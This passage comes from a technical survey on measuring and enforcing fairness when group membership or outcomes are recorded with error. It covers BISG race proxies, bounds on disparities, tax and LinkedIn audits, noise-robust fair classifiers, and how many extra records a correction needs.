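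Replacing the probabilities with labels removes this property. With two groups and no controls, the regression on labels gives the true gap multiplied by the difference in average probability between people labeled 1 and people labeled 0. Here that difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the estimate is 8 points. Kurbucz generalizes this factor to any number of groups, any controls and any way of simplifying the probabilities. The labels distort the estimates unless the information they keep is uncorrelated with the information they discard. With more than two groups, the factor becomes a matrix, so some gaps shrink more than others and part of one group's effect can show up in another's coefficient. An auditor can calculate the matrix from the probabilities and controls without knowing anyone's true group.

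The confidence intervals suffer too. If the bias is ν times the standard error, a nominal 95% interval contains the truth with probability

Φ(1.96 − ν) − Φ(−1.96 − ν),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. A bias of two standard errors cuts this from 95% to 48%. More data make things worse, since the standard error falls while the bias stays the same.

Kurbucz simulated samples of 8,000 people in four groups and simplified the same probabilities in several ways. The second column shows the share of each group's own effect that remains after simplification, and the third shows how often a 95% interval for the hardest comparison contained the true value.

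| What the analyst keeps | Share of effect that survives | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 100% | 95% |
| Probabilities rounded to a grid of 0.2 | 82–89% | 91% |
| The two largest probabilities | 57–75% | 68% |
| Only labels with a probability above 60% | 35–48% | 53% |
| The likeliest group | 30–42% | 1% |

The interval based on the likeliest group was also 39% narrower than the correct one, so the worst method looked the most precise.

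Using probabilities instead of labels helps only if the probabilities are accurate for every combination of controls and provide no further information about the decision once we know the true group and the controls. In the first row of the neighborhood example, the probability also indicates which area someone lives in, and the slope is 100/0.4 = 250 points, an impossible gap. Kurbucz therefore used probabilities based on surname alone, and controlled for each voter's precinct, in an audit of turnout among 464,700 people in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, over five November elections. Compared with White voters, true turnout was 0.55 standard deviations lower for Hispanic voters and 0.53 lower for Asian voters. The regression on probabilities gave 0.52 for both, while labeling each voter with the most likely group gave 0.45 and 0.43. For Black voters, however, the true gap was 0.08,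 and the regression on probabilities gave only 0.01, compared with 0.04 using labels.

In a second audit, Kurbucz predicted race in US census data from occupation, family relationships and similar variables, then used the probabilities to estimate racial gaps in income. Two of the three combinations of gaps came out about seven times too large. Occupation affects income whatever a person's race, so the probabilities were related to income for reasons other than race.

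### Bounds without assumptions about the lender

A larger sample can't replace these assumptions. In *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) construct two systems that rank people by scores spread evenly between 0 and 2. Both systems label everyone who scores at least 1 as group 1 and everyone else as group 0. In the first system, a coin flip unrelated to the score determines each person's true group, so the ranking is fair. In the second, the labels are correct, so every member of group 1 outranks every member of group 0. An auditor who sees only scores and labels can't distinguish the two systems.

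Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, therefore calculate every gap that the data allow. The lender's file gives approval rates by surname and area, and the census gives the racial mix by surname and area, but no dataset contains both race and decisions. Consider the richer neighborhood in the third row of the example, where 70 of 100 applicants belong to group 1 and the lender approves 77. Only 30 people belong to group 0, so at least 47 of those approved must belong to group 1, and at most 70 can. In general, the share of people who are both in group 1 and approved lies between

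max(0, P(A = 1 | z) + P(Ŷ = 1 | z) − 1) and min(P(A = 1 | z), P(Ŷ = 1 | z)).

In the poorer neighborhood, 30 applicants belong to group 1 and the lender approved 23 applicants, so anywhere from 0 to 23 of those approved could belong to group 1. Across both neighborhoods, the lender approved between 47 and 93 of the 100 members of group 1. Since it approved 100 people in all, the gap in approval rates lies between −6 and 86 percentage points, and the data can't show which group has the higher rate.

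These bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data. They are equal only if the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the decision for everyone, as in the first row of the example, where the area determines the decision. The same approach works for gaps in true positive and false positive rates. In the mortgage data that Kallus and colleagues examined, the range of possible disparities was wide when location and income were the proxies. The range was narrow in a study of doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, because genetic data predicted race well.

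The method assumes that the census probabilities apply to the lender's applicants, but it assumes nothing about how the lender treats people. If Black residents of an area apply for loans less often than their White neighbors, the census probabilities overstate the Black share of applicants, and the bounds may not contain the true disparity.

### Tighter bounds from a few known labels

An auditor who knows the true race of some people can do better. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine the weighted gap with the slope from regressing the decision on the probability. Write b for the probability of belonging to group 1. The weighted gap differs from the true one as in Chen and colleagues' result, with b in place of Z. For the slope,

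slope = true gap + E[cov(Ŷ, b | A)] / var(b).

The true gap lies between the two estimates if both covariances have the same sign. When both are positive, members of group 1 do better than members of group 0 with the same b, and within each group, people with a higher b do better. The weighted gap is then a lower limit and the slope an upper limit. When both are negative, the slope is the lower limit and the weighted gap the upper limit.

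The table applies these estimates to the four lending policies.

| What approvals depend on | True gap | Range from Kallus and colleagues | Weighted gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area only | 40 | 40 | 40 | 250 |
| Area, with a preference for group 0 | 10 | −14 to 94 | 18.4 | 115 |
| Area, with a preference for group 1 | 30 | −6 to 86 | 21.6 | 135 |
| Group only | 20 | −52 to 68 | 3.2 | 20 |

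In the third row, both conditions hold, and the weighted gap proves that group 1 does better, which the data alone could not. The slope gives no useful upper limit there, so the auditor should keep the 86 points from the other method. In the second row, the lender favors group 0 within areas but approves more people in the area dominated by group 1. The covariances have opposite signs, and both estimates are too high. To use the method, the auditor has to rule out this pattern, and checks for it by estimating the covariances among people whose race is known. In voting data, Elzayn and colleagues obtained bounds up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods. They also turn these bounds into constraints for training a classifier.

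The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't ask taxpayers about race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues inferred it with BISG in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025). They also matched some taxpayers to voter registration records that include race, which let them check the signs of the covariances. They estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Uncertainty about race accounts for most of the width of that range, but even the lower end is a large disparity. The range could be wrong if registered voters differ from other taxpayers in a way that changes a sign.

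### Surnames as an instrument

With a stronger assumption, surnames can give a single estimate of the disparity. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, propose a method called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the decision among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics. Under this assumption, approval rates differ between two surnames in the same area only because their racial mix differs.

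Suppose that in one area 90% of applicants with the first surname are Black and 10% are White, and the lender approves 52% of them. Of those with the second surname, 20% are Black and 80% are White, and it approves 66%. If mB and mW are the approval rates for Black and White applicants,

0.9·mB + 0.1·mW = 52%

0.2·mB + 0.8·mW = 66%.

The solution is mB = 50% and mW = 70%, a gap of 20 points. If the two surnames are equally common, assigning each person to their most likely group would give a gap of 14 points, and weighting people by their group probabilities would give about 10. With thousands of surnames, most of them rare, an analyst can't solve the equations directly, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model to all the surnames, using BISG probabilities as input.

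The weighted method assumes that race makes no difference to the decision among people with the same surname and area, which comes close to assuming that the discrimination an auditor is looking for doesn't exist. BIRDiE allows race to affect the decision and instead assumes that the surname has no separate effect. According to *ℓBISG*, this assumption is often more credible, but it still fails if a loan officer reacts to how foreign a name sounds. It can also fail when racial categories are broad. For instance, surnames distinguish Asian Americans of Vietnamese and Indian descent, and if the two groups have different incomes, their approval rates will differ for reasons that the model attributes to race.

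BIRDiE also needs accurate probabilities for the population under study. It compares people who live in the same place, which allows the decision to depend on location. Using BISG probabilities without such comparisons would attribute neighborhood effects to race. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests inferring race from surnames alone as another way to avoid this error. The estimates remain correct in large samples but vary more, since surnames without addresses are less informative about race.

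### An audit system in daily use

LinkedIn now runs fairness checks using inferred race. About 6% of its US members have reported their race in a voluntary survey, too few and too self-selected a group for most audits. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines these reports with BISG probabilities and calculates weighted averages. One team holds the racial probabilities and another holds the scores from the algorithm being tested. They exchange encrypted data, decrypt only the totals for each group, and then delete the individual records. The system also replaces about 5% of the self-reports with a random wrong answer, so that nobody can be sure what any member reported.

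Osoba and colleagues report two audits. In a system that ranks members, they found no evidence that it placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members too high or too low in the top six positions. In a system that recommends items, ranking quality did not differ significantly between six racial groups, but in every group it was below 80% of the figure for the full test data. They suspect that the audited members were unusual, because the audit excludes people outside the US and in some states with strict privacy laws.

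These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. Weighted averages understate a disparity if the algorithm favors one group over another among people with similar names and addresses. In addition, LinkedIn's test detects a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates with 95% intervals, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, compared with 2 times in an ordinary significance test.

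## Training fair classifiers with noisy group labels

A lender can limit the gap between two groups by training its classifier to minimize the usual loss subject to a constraint, such as a demographic parity gap of at most 5 percentage points. If the group labels contain errors, the classifier may satisfy the constraint for the recorded groups but violate it for the true groups. Random errors are easy to allow for if the lender knows how common they are and the classifier does not use the labels as an input. Otherwise, the guarantees are much weaker.

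### A stricter limit

The simplest correction tightens the constraint. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, assume that the people recorded in each group are a mixture of random members of both true groups. The contamination formula then says that the recorded gap is (1 − c1 − c0) times the true gap. This factor is positive if the labels are better than chance, so the true gap is at most t exactly when the recorded gap is at most

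(1 − c1 − c0) × t.

The lender estimates the two contamination rates, calculates this stricter limit and passes it to any training algorithm that accepts one.

With two equally large groups and 10% of labels wrong in each, a 5-point limit on the true gap becomes a 4-point limit on the recorded gap. In the earlier example where group 1 made up a tenth of applicants, the recorded gap was 49% of the true gap, so the limit becomes 2.4 points. A lender that kept the limit at 5 points in that example could end up with a true gap of 10 points. A limit of zero stays zero, so it needs no correction.

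The same rule works for the gap in true positive rates if the contamination rates are calculated among repayers only. If 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 repay, then 6.9% of the repayers recorded in group 1 actually belong to group 0, and 14.3% of those recorded in group 0 belong to group 1. The factor is therefore 0.79 instead of 0.8. Equalized odds adds a second constraint for defaulters.

The rule also requires that the classifier not use the recorded group in its decisions. In the earlier case of two equally large groups with 10% of labels wrong, true approval rates of 60% and 40% appear as 58% and 42%. Suppose the lender now uses the recorded group to bring both recorded rates to 50%, refusing a random 14% of the approved applicants recorded in group 1 and approving a random 14% of the refused applicants recorded in group 0. The recorded gap is then zero, but the true approval rates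 are 53% and 47%, because mislabeled members of group 1 were exempt from the extra refusals and eligible for the extra approvals, while the reverse was true for mislabeled members of group 0.

Lamy and colleagues tested their rule on COMPAS data after flipping 15% of the race labels. The gap measured on the true labels stayed close to the chosen limit, but far exceeded it when they trained with the unadjusted limit. The flips imitated a privacy measure in which the data's owner randomizes some labels before release so that nobody can be sure of any individual's race. The rule suits this case best because the owner can publish the error rates and knows that the errors are random, neither of which is true when labels are inferred from names and addresses.

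### Adjusting decisions after training

Hardt and colleagues enforce equalized odds without retraining the classifier. Their method randomly changes some of its decisions, with probabilities that depend on the decision and the person's group. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study the case where the probabilities come from flawed group labels but the decision-maker knows each person's true group when applying them. An employer might be in this position. American lenders making non-mortgage loans could not use the method, because they may not base decisions on race.

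In this example, two groups are equally large, and half the applicants in each would repay. The original classifier approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 1, and 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group 0. With correct group labels, the method leaves group 0's decisions unchanged and reverses a quarter of group 1's at random, making them less accurate so that the two groups' rates match. The table shows the result when some of the group labels used to set the reversal probabilities are wrong.

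| Wrong labels in each group | Repayers approved, group 1 | Repayers approved, group 0 | Gap in true and false positive rates | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 0 | 30% |
| 10% | 73.2% | 70% | 3.2 points | 28.4% |
| 30% | 80.6% | 70% | 10.6 points | 24.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 20% |

Wrong group labels make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the method changes fewer decisions. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information about group membership, and the method leaves the original classifier unchanged.

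Awasthi and colleagues prove that the gap never exceeds the original gap under two conditions. For each outcome, the two groups' label error rates must add up to no more than 100%. Among people with the same true group and outcome, label errors must also be unrelated to the original classifier's decisions. The second condition is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a classifier approves 80 of 100 repayers in each group, so the true positive rates are equal, but 10 of group 1's refused repayers are recorded in group 0. The recorded rates are then 80/90 = 89% for group 1 and 80/110 = 73% for group 0. The method would equalize these recorded rates and so create a gap between the true ones.

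The paper gives the example of surnames, which might satisfy the condition if the lender judges creditworthiness by income. Addresses are less likely to satisfy it, because they are also related to income.

Flawed group labels usually lead to no more wrong decisions than correct labels do, as in the table. Awasthi and colleagues prove this only for groups and outcomes of equal size with a single error rate, and in one of their simulations the share of wrong decisions rises slightly, from 40% to 40.7%. Any reduction in wrong decisions is hardly a benefit, though, because it comes from leaving more of the unfairness in place.

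In their tests on real data, the adjustment sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups and sometimes widened them. Using a survey of 1,885 people, they predicted sex from two personality scores, with a 40% error rate, and used the predictions to adjust classifiers of drug use. For amphetamines, the gap in true positive rates fell from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap in false positive rates from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the gap in true positive rates barely changed and the gap in false positive rates rose from 5.2 to 7.3, which they attribute to the small sample. In census data on income, they concentrated the label errors among people the classifier had misclassified, and the gaps then grew sharply even at moderate error rates.

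### Inverting the confusion matrix

Many fairness rules compare groups by a ratio. Under the American four-fifths rule, for instance, a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Multiplying the limit by a constant does not work for ratios. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* instead estimates the rate for each true group and applies the constraint to those estimates. This method also works with more than two groups and with measures such as the share of approved applicants who default.

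The method needs the chance that a member of each true group receives each label. These chances form a confusion matrix that turns true counts into recorded counts, so its inverse turns recorded counts back into true ones. Suppose 10% of each group has the wrong label, and the records show 90 approvals among 180 people in group 1 and 330 among 820 in group 0. The approval rates are 50% and 40.2%. The second is 80.5% of the first, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule. But the estimated number of approvals in the true group 1 is

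(0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 330) / 0.8 = 60,

and the estimated size of the group is (0.9 × 180 − 0.1 × 820)/0.8 = 100. The same steps give 360 approvals among 900 people in group 0. The true rates are 60% and 40%, a ratio of 67%, and the lender fails.

During training, the algorithm repeats this calculation for each candidate classifier and rejects those whose estimated ratio is too low. The paper proves that, with enough data, the result very probably has a loss no higher than that of the best truly fair classifier and falls only slightly short of the required ratio. The proof assumes that the best fair classifier approves some minimum number of people in each group. The theorem's constants are so large that it is of little use for real datasets. For a linear classifier with ten covariates, error rates of 30% and 10%, approved members of each group making up at least 10% of all applicants, and an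 allowed shortfall of 0.15 in the ratio, the lender would need roughly 700 billion records before the stated formula gave any guarantee.

The main experiment is more informative. It used census data on 48,842 people to predict who earns more than $50,000, after recording 30% of women as men and 10% of men as women. The paper measured the ratio of positive prediction rates between the sexes on test data with the same errors, which make every method look fairer than it is. The last column below corrects for this with the contamination formula, given that about a third of the people in the data are women.

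| Training method | Accuracy | Ratio by recorded sex | Approximate ratio by true sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 80% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Constraint on recorded sex | 76% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Tightened limit, 10-point gap allowed | 78% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Tightened limit, 4-point gap allowed | 67% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Confusion matrix | 76% | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Using the confusion matrix gives a much fairer classifier than applying the constraint to the recorded labels, at the same accuracy. But predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 would be equally accurate, because 76% of the people in the data earn that or less, and it would treat the sexes identically. When the allowed gap was 1 point, the classifier trained under the tightened limit was only 35% accurate. The optimizer probably failed to find a good solution, since the same constant prediction meets any limit on the gap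 with 76% accuracy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against Lamy and colleagues' rule.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) uses a better design on the same census data. It flips 20% of the training labels, leaves the test labels unchanged and compares methods on the same 100 random splits.

### Planning for the worst errors

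A lender may know only that at most 10% of its group labels are wrong, and have no reason to think the errors are random. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, prove a limit on the gap in approval rates that such errors can hide. If the errors leave group sizes unchanged and affect at most 10% of each group, a classifier that approves all recorded groups at the same rate approves each true group at a rate within 10 percentage points of the overall rate. The approval rates of two true groups can therefore differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

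Errors can cause a gap of that size. Suppose the recorded approval rate is 50% in each of two groups of 1,000, but the records mislabel 100 approved members of group 1 and 100 refused members of group 0. Group 1's true approval rate is then 60% and group 0's is 40%. If the errors were random, a recorded gap of zero would mean a true gap of zero.

Wang and colleagues offer two ways to protect against such cases. The first trains a classifier that satisfies the constraint for every possible group within the permitted distance of the recorded one. This can be very restrictive. Suppose no group's approval rate may exceed the overall rate by more than 5 points. A classifier that approves half of each recorded group fails, because one true group's rate might be 60%. The only classifiers that pass approve either nobody or at least 95% of all applicants.

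The second method uses the probability that an applicant belongs to each true group, given the recorded group. The lender can estimate these probabilities from a small sample with both labels. Like Kallus and colleagues' audits, the method considers every way of dividing approvals and refusals among the true groups that agrees with these probabilities. It then trains a classifier that is fair in all of them. The probabilities rule out many impossible cases when some mistakes are much more common than others. They do not help in the example with two groups of 1,000, where group 1's true rate could still be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The paper proves that an idealized version of the algorithm finds the best solution, but offers a faster version for practical use.

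Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, assume an even more hostile setting, in which an adversary sees the complete data, knows how the lender will train its classifier and can change anyone's group label, up to a fixed share of the sample. Applicants who strategically misreport their group might come close to this setting, as might an imputation program with correlated errors.

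False labels distort the measured approval rates of small groups most. Suppose a classifier approves 10 of 50 applicants in group 1 (20%) and 380 of 950 in group 0 (40%). The adversary moves 20 refused members of group 1 into group 0, which changes only 2% of the labels. The recorded rates become 10/30 = 33% and 380/970 = 39%, and their ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Celis and colleagues therefore add a second constraint, which requires the approved members of each recorded group to be at least a minimum share of all applicants, because a few false labels can't change the ratio much when every group has many approvals.

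If the adversary controls a share η of the labels, the resulting classifier's accuracy is within about 2η of the best fair classifier's. For a required ratio τ, the true ratio can fall short by about

8ητ / (λ − 2η),

where λ is the smallest share of all applicants who belong to any one group and get approval from the best fair classifier. With τ = 0.8 and λ = 10%, false labels for 0.1% of applicants reduce the guaranteed ratio to 0.73. At 1%, the shortfall is 0.8 and the guarantee is empty. The paper also proves that no method can do better by more than a constant factor without a large loss of accuracy, but the gap between its two results leaves room for a guarantee over a hundred times tighter.

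The method did better in experiments than this formula suggests. Celis and colleagues tested it on COMPAS data against two adversaries, each of which changed 3.5% of the sex labels, and measured fairness on the correct labels. Their classifier had a fairness ratio of 0.92 against the first adversary and 0.91 against the second, compared with 0.80 without a constraint, while accuracy fell from 67% to 60% and 61%. Lamy and colleagues' rule reached a ratio of 0.97 against the second adversary, with 57% accuracy. Adjusting decisions after training gave 65% accuracy against the first adversary but a ratio of only 0.87. None of these methods was best on both measures, so the choice depends on how much accuracy the decision-maker will give up for fairness.

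### Groups predicted by another model

Sometimes one dataset records group membership and another records outcomes, and the two share only covariates. A developer can train a model on the first dataset and use it to predict groups in the second. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, calculate the worst violation of equalized odds that the model's errors could hide. Their main condition, which the developer can check, is that the model is accurate enough relative to the classifier. They do not require the model's errors to be random.

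Suppose a quarter of all applicants are repayers whom the model places in group 1, another quarter are repayers whom it places in group 0, and the lender approves 80% of each. If the model mislabels 4% of all applicants, half in each direction, the true gap in approval rates between the two groups' repayers could be as large as 16 percentage points in favor of either group. The gap is that large when all the mislabeled applicants are repayers and the lender approves everyone mislabeled in one direction and rejects everyone mislabeled in the other.

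Suppose the model's only mistakes are placing members of group 0 in group 1, and that the misplaced people are all repayers. If the lender refused them all, the true approval rate among repayers is 0.20/0.21 = 95% in group 1 and 0.20/0.29 = 69% in group 0, a gap of 26 points. If the lender approved them all, group 0's rate is 7 points higher than group 1's. The lender can reduce the worst-case gap by deliberately approving repayers at different rates in the two predicted groups. Approving about 75% of repayers in predicted group 1 and 85% in predicted group 0 limits the gap to about 16 points in either direction.

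This is the main result of Bharti and colleagues. Equalizing rates across predicted groups minimizes the worst case only if the model makes equally many mistakes in each direction. They choose the new rates by solving a linear program, similar to the one Hardt and colleagues use. (The version printed in the paper reverses two signs that appear correctly in its theorem.)

They tested the method on 224,316 chest X-rays, where one neural network predicted whether an image showed any abnormality and another predicted the patient's sex with an error rate of 2.3%. Before correction, they could certify only that the gap in true positive rates between the sexes was at most 10 points. Their method reduced this bound to 6. Simply equalizing the rates across the predicted sexes gave a smaller actual gap but a weaker guarantee. A hospital that never sees the true labels can't confirm the smaller gap,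 so it has to decide whether the likely result or the worst case matters more.

### Comparing the methods

In the broadest comparison, *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) tested 14 classifiers: two without fairness constraints, seven that assume correct group labels, three designed for noisy labels and two that use no group labels. They used Californian census data on public health insurance and employment, as well as data on law school admissions and hospital readmissions of diabetes patients. In each dataset, they flipped between 10% and 90% of the sex labels, repeated every test ten times and measured fairness using the true labels.

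Four methods performed consistently well. Two assume that the group labels are correct. One of these gives each combination of group and outcome a balanced weight before training, and the other turns the fairness constraint into a series of ordinary classification problems with unequal costs. The third method was designed for labels randomized to protect privacy. The fourth, adversarially reweighted learning, never uses group labels. It trains a second network to find regions of the data where the classifier makes many mistakes, then gives more weight to people in those regions. Both methods from Wang and colleagues did poorly. The one based on group probabilities was inaccurate on every dataset, and its fairness varied with the noise.

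Ghosh and colleagues conclude that methods designed for noise, or without any group labels, can match methods that rely on labels. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, partly because of how they measured fairness. Their score is

(difference in false positive rates + difference in true positive rates) / 2,

with signs kept. If women have a true positive rate 10 points below men's and a false positive rate 10 points above, the score is a perfect zero, although the classifier is worse for women in both respects.

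The range of noise is also less demanding than it sounds. Flipping 90% of the labels mostly swaps the names of the two groups, so it preserves as much information as flipping 10%. The hardest case is 50%, where the labels are useless. Several methods still scored well there, so something other than the labels must have made them fair. They may have done well because they did not use sex when making predictions, whereas the two unconstrained classifiers did. The study did not include an unconstrained classifier without sex as an input, which would have tested this explanation.

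Later studies find that noise in group labels does affect fairness. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) compares groups by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On three tabular datasets, fairness under older methods worsened as the share of wrong labels grew. The paper's own method did best at every noise level, but each dataset had only three runs.

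*FairSplit* (2026) separates the effects of wrong and missing group labels. It trains classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with some of the group labels removed or flipped. Ordinary training, which ignores group labels, leaves a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points.

| Share of labels affected | Gap with missing labels | Gap with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.8 points | 28.3 points |
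| 30% | 28.0 points | 53.1 points |
| 50% | 36.7 points | 54.0 points |

Flipping 30% of the labels eliminated all of the benefit, while removing 30% left most of it. A developer who doubts some labels may therefore do better to delete them, as long as the remaining labels are representative.

The contamination formula may explain the sudden loss. If the groups are about equally large, the recorded gap is 0.8 × 28.3 = 23 points with 10% of labels flipped and 0.4 × 53.1 = 21 points with 30% flipped. Both are close to the gap that remains when 10% of labels are missing. The method may be reducing the recorded gap to about the same level each time, without allowing for the larger true gap. If so, a tighter target, as in Lamy and colleagues' rule, might recover some of the benefit.

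### Groups inferred from the covariates

Some recent methods replace group labels with hidden groups inferred from the covariates. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) fits a mixture model, which treats the population as several overlapping clusters and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each one. It then removes the part of every covariate that these probabilities predict, and limits how strongly the classifier's predictions can depend on the clusters.

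This protects a racial group only if the clusters correspond to race. Among loan applicants, the clearest clusters might separate homeowners from renters, or students from pensioners. The paper shows that its method recovers the hidden groups increasingly well if they are distinct enough and the mixture model is correct. It also states that protection for the true groups can weaken if either condition fails. A lender without any group labels can't check whether these conditions hold.

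*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (2026) sorts medical images into clusters by appearance (seven in its preferred version) and trains a classifier to perform well in all of them, without using demographic labels. In three datasets, the clusters matched patients' demographic groups only weakly, but the classifier was both fairer and more accurate across those groups than methods trained with demographic labels. The clusters did differ in how often the images showed malignant disease, so the classifier may have improved on kinds of cases that were difficult in every demographic group. Establishing that it was fairer still required demographic labels in the test data.

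## What the corrections must know and how much data they cost

Correcting for measurement error requires knowledge of the error process, such as the error rates a0 and a1 or the variance of the noise in recorded incomes. A corrected estimate also needs more records to reach the same precision. A lender may have millions of loans on file and not know how many of the records are wrong. Researchers who scramble survey answers to protect privacy know the error rates exactly but need a larger sample.

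### When the assumed error rates are wrong

Suppose the recorded repayment rates in two groups are 57% and 43%, a gap of 14 points, and 15% of outcomes are wrong in each direction in both groups. J is then 0.7 and the true gap is 14/0.7 = 20 points. A lender that assumed error rates of 10% would use a J of 0.8 and report a gap of 17.5 points, while one that assumed 20% would use 0.6 and report 23.3. An error of 0.1 in J matters more when the records are worse. If J were 0.3, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 6, and a lender that assumed a J of 0.2 would report 30.

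Estimates of a rare outcome's frequency are even more sensitive to the assumed error rates. If 20% of loans are recorded as defaults, and defaults and non-defaults are mislabeled at the same rate, the true default rate is 12.5% when that error rate is 10%, about 7% when it is 15%, and zero when it is 20%.

Only a fairly large audit can rule out mistakes of this size. If the lender checks 100 true repayers and 100 true defaulters and finds wrong records for 15% of each, the standard error of J is 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for J runs from about 0.6 to 0.8, so the true gap could be anywhere from 17.5 to 23 points even if the recorded gap is exact.

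A lender that only ranks applicants can skip this audit. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues show in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that training a classifier to maximize AUC does not require it either.

### Where knowledge of the errors comes from

An analyst can learn about the errors in four main ways. Each works somewhat differently for outcomes, covariates and group membership.

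| Source | Outcomes | Covariates | Group membership | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation sample | Check some loans against the original payments | Get payroll records for some applicants | Ask some applicants their race | Errors are alike inside and outside the sample | People who agree to a check have better records |
| Repeated measurements or an instrument | Find independent records of repayment | Compare an application form with a tax return | Compare labels from separate sources | Errors in different records are unrelated | Both records copy the same mistake |
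| Anchor points | Find applicants certain to repay or default | Same method, but only for yes-or-no covariates | Find surnames or areas that belong to one group | The truth is certain for some people | Nobody's true value is certain |
| Functional form | Assume a probit or logit curve | Assume a straight line and skewed true values | Assume that groups form clusters of a known shape | The assumed shape is right | Another shape fits as well but implies other errors |

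Correcting with a validation sample requires the fewest assumptions, but the sample must contain enough examples of each class. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended items were in a catalog, then corrected the results with error rates estimated from human labels. For the film catalog MovieLens, one of the two error rates was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero.

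Correcting for measurement error takes more repeated measurements for a yes-or-no variable than for a covariate such as income. Two measurements of income are enough to correct a slope if their errors are independent. Two yes-or-no records of repayment provide only three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the true repayment rate and two error rates for each record. A third record raises both numbers to seven, so the analyst can solve for all the unknowns.

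The functional-form method for covariates relies on the shape of the income distribution. Suppose that repayment Y depends on true income in a straight line, and recorded income X′ contains classical error. With the means subtracted and all errors independent, the true slope is

average of X′Y² / average of X′²Y.

In a large sample, the noise drops out of both averages, and both depend on the skewness of true income. If true incomes are symmetric, both averages are close to zero and their ratio is meaningless.

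### Anchor points and close neighbors

Machine-learning researchers often apply the plateau argument of Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton without a probit curve. They estimate the error rates from anchor points, which are people whose true outcome is certain. According to *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021), researchers usually find these people by fitting a model to the recorded outcomes and picking those with the most extreme predictions.

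The procedure always selects anchor points, even if no applicant's outcome is certain. Suppose the best applicants repay 95% of the time and the worst 5%, and both error rates are 10%. The highest and lowest recorded probabilities are 86% and 14%. The lender concludes that 14% of outcomes are wrong in each direction and that J is 0.72, when it is actually 0.8. It therefore corrects a recorded gap of 16 points to 22 instead of 20. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) shows that, for any number of categories, this mistake makes the estimated confusion matrix equal to the true one multiplied by a matrix of the supposed anchor points' true probabilities.

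Chance can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a lender sorts applicants who are certain to repay into 20 groups of 20, and 10% of their records are wrong. The chance that all 20 records are right is 12% for any one group, but 93% for at least one of the 20 groups, and one such group would make a1 look like zero. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces*, avoid this by subtracting a margin for sampling error from each estimate before taking the largest.

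*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that a dataset may have too few identifiable anchor points even if the model is perfect, and proposes using near neighbors instead. If each case has the same true label as its two nearest neighbors, their three recorded labels work like three measurements of one outcome, and we can estimate the error rates from the pattern of agreement. *Beyond Images* (2022) adds that anchor points are especially hard to find when the covariates are low quality.

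For loans, the neighbor method has the same weakness as discarding surprising outcomes, because it treats real differences in repayment as recording errors. If three similar applicants each have an 80% chance of repaying and their outcomes are independent, all three will have the same outcome only 52% of the time. *Dual T* (2020) notes that error rates can't be identified from noisy labels without some knowledge of the clean labels. A lender that drops one assumption therefore has to replace it with another.

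### How many more records a correction needs

Now suppose the lender knows a0 and a1 exactly. It estimates the true repayment rate θ by subtracting a0 from the recorded rate p and dividing by J. Dividing an estimate by J divides its standard error by J and its variance by J². With n records, the variance is

p(1 − p) / (n·J²),

compared with θ(1 − θ)/n for perfect records. If about half of applicants repay and the two kinds of error are equally common, p(1 − p) and θ(1 − θ) are nearly equal, so the lender needs about 1/J² times as many records. With J = 0.7, that is 1/0.49, or about twice as many. With J = 0.5 it is four times as many.

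The ratio of the two variances is exactly 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the recorded and true outcomes. The same formula approximates the ratio for group labels and covariates if they explain only a small part of the outcome.

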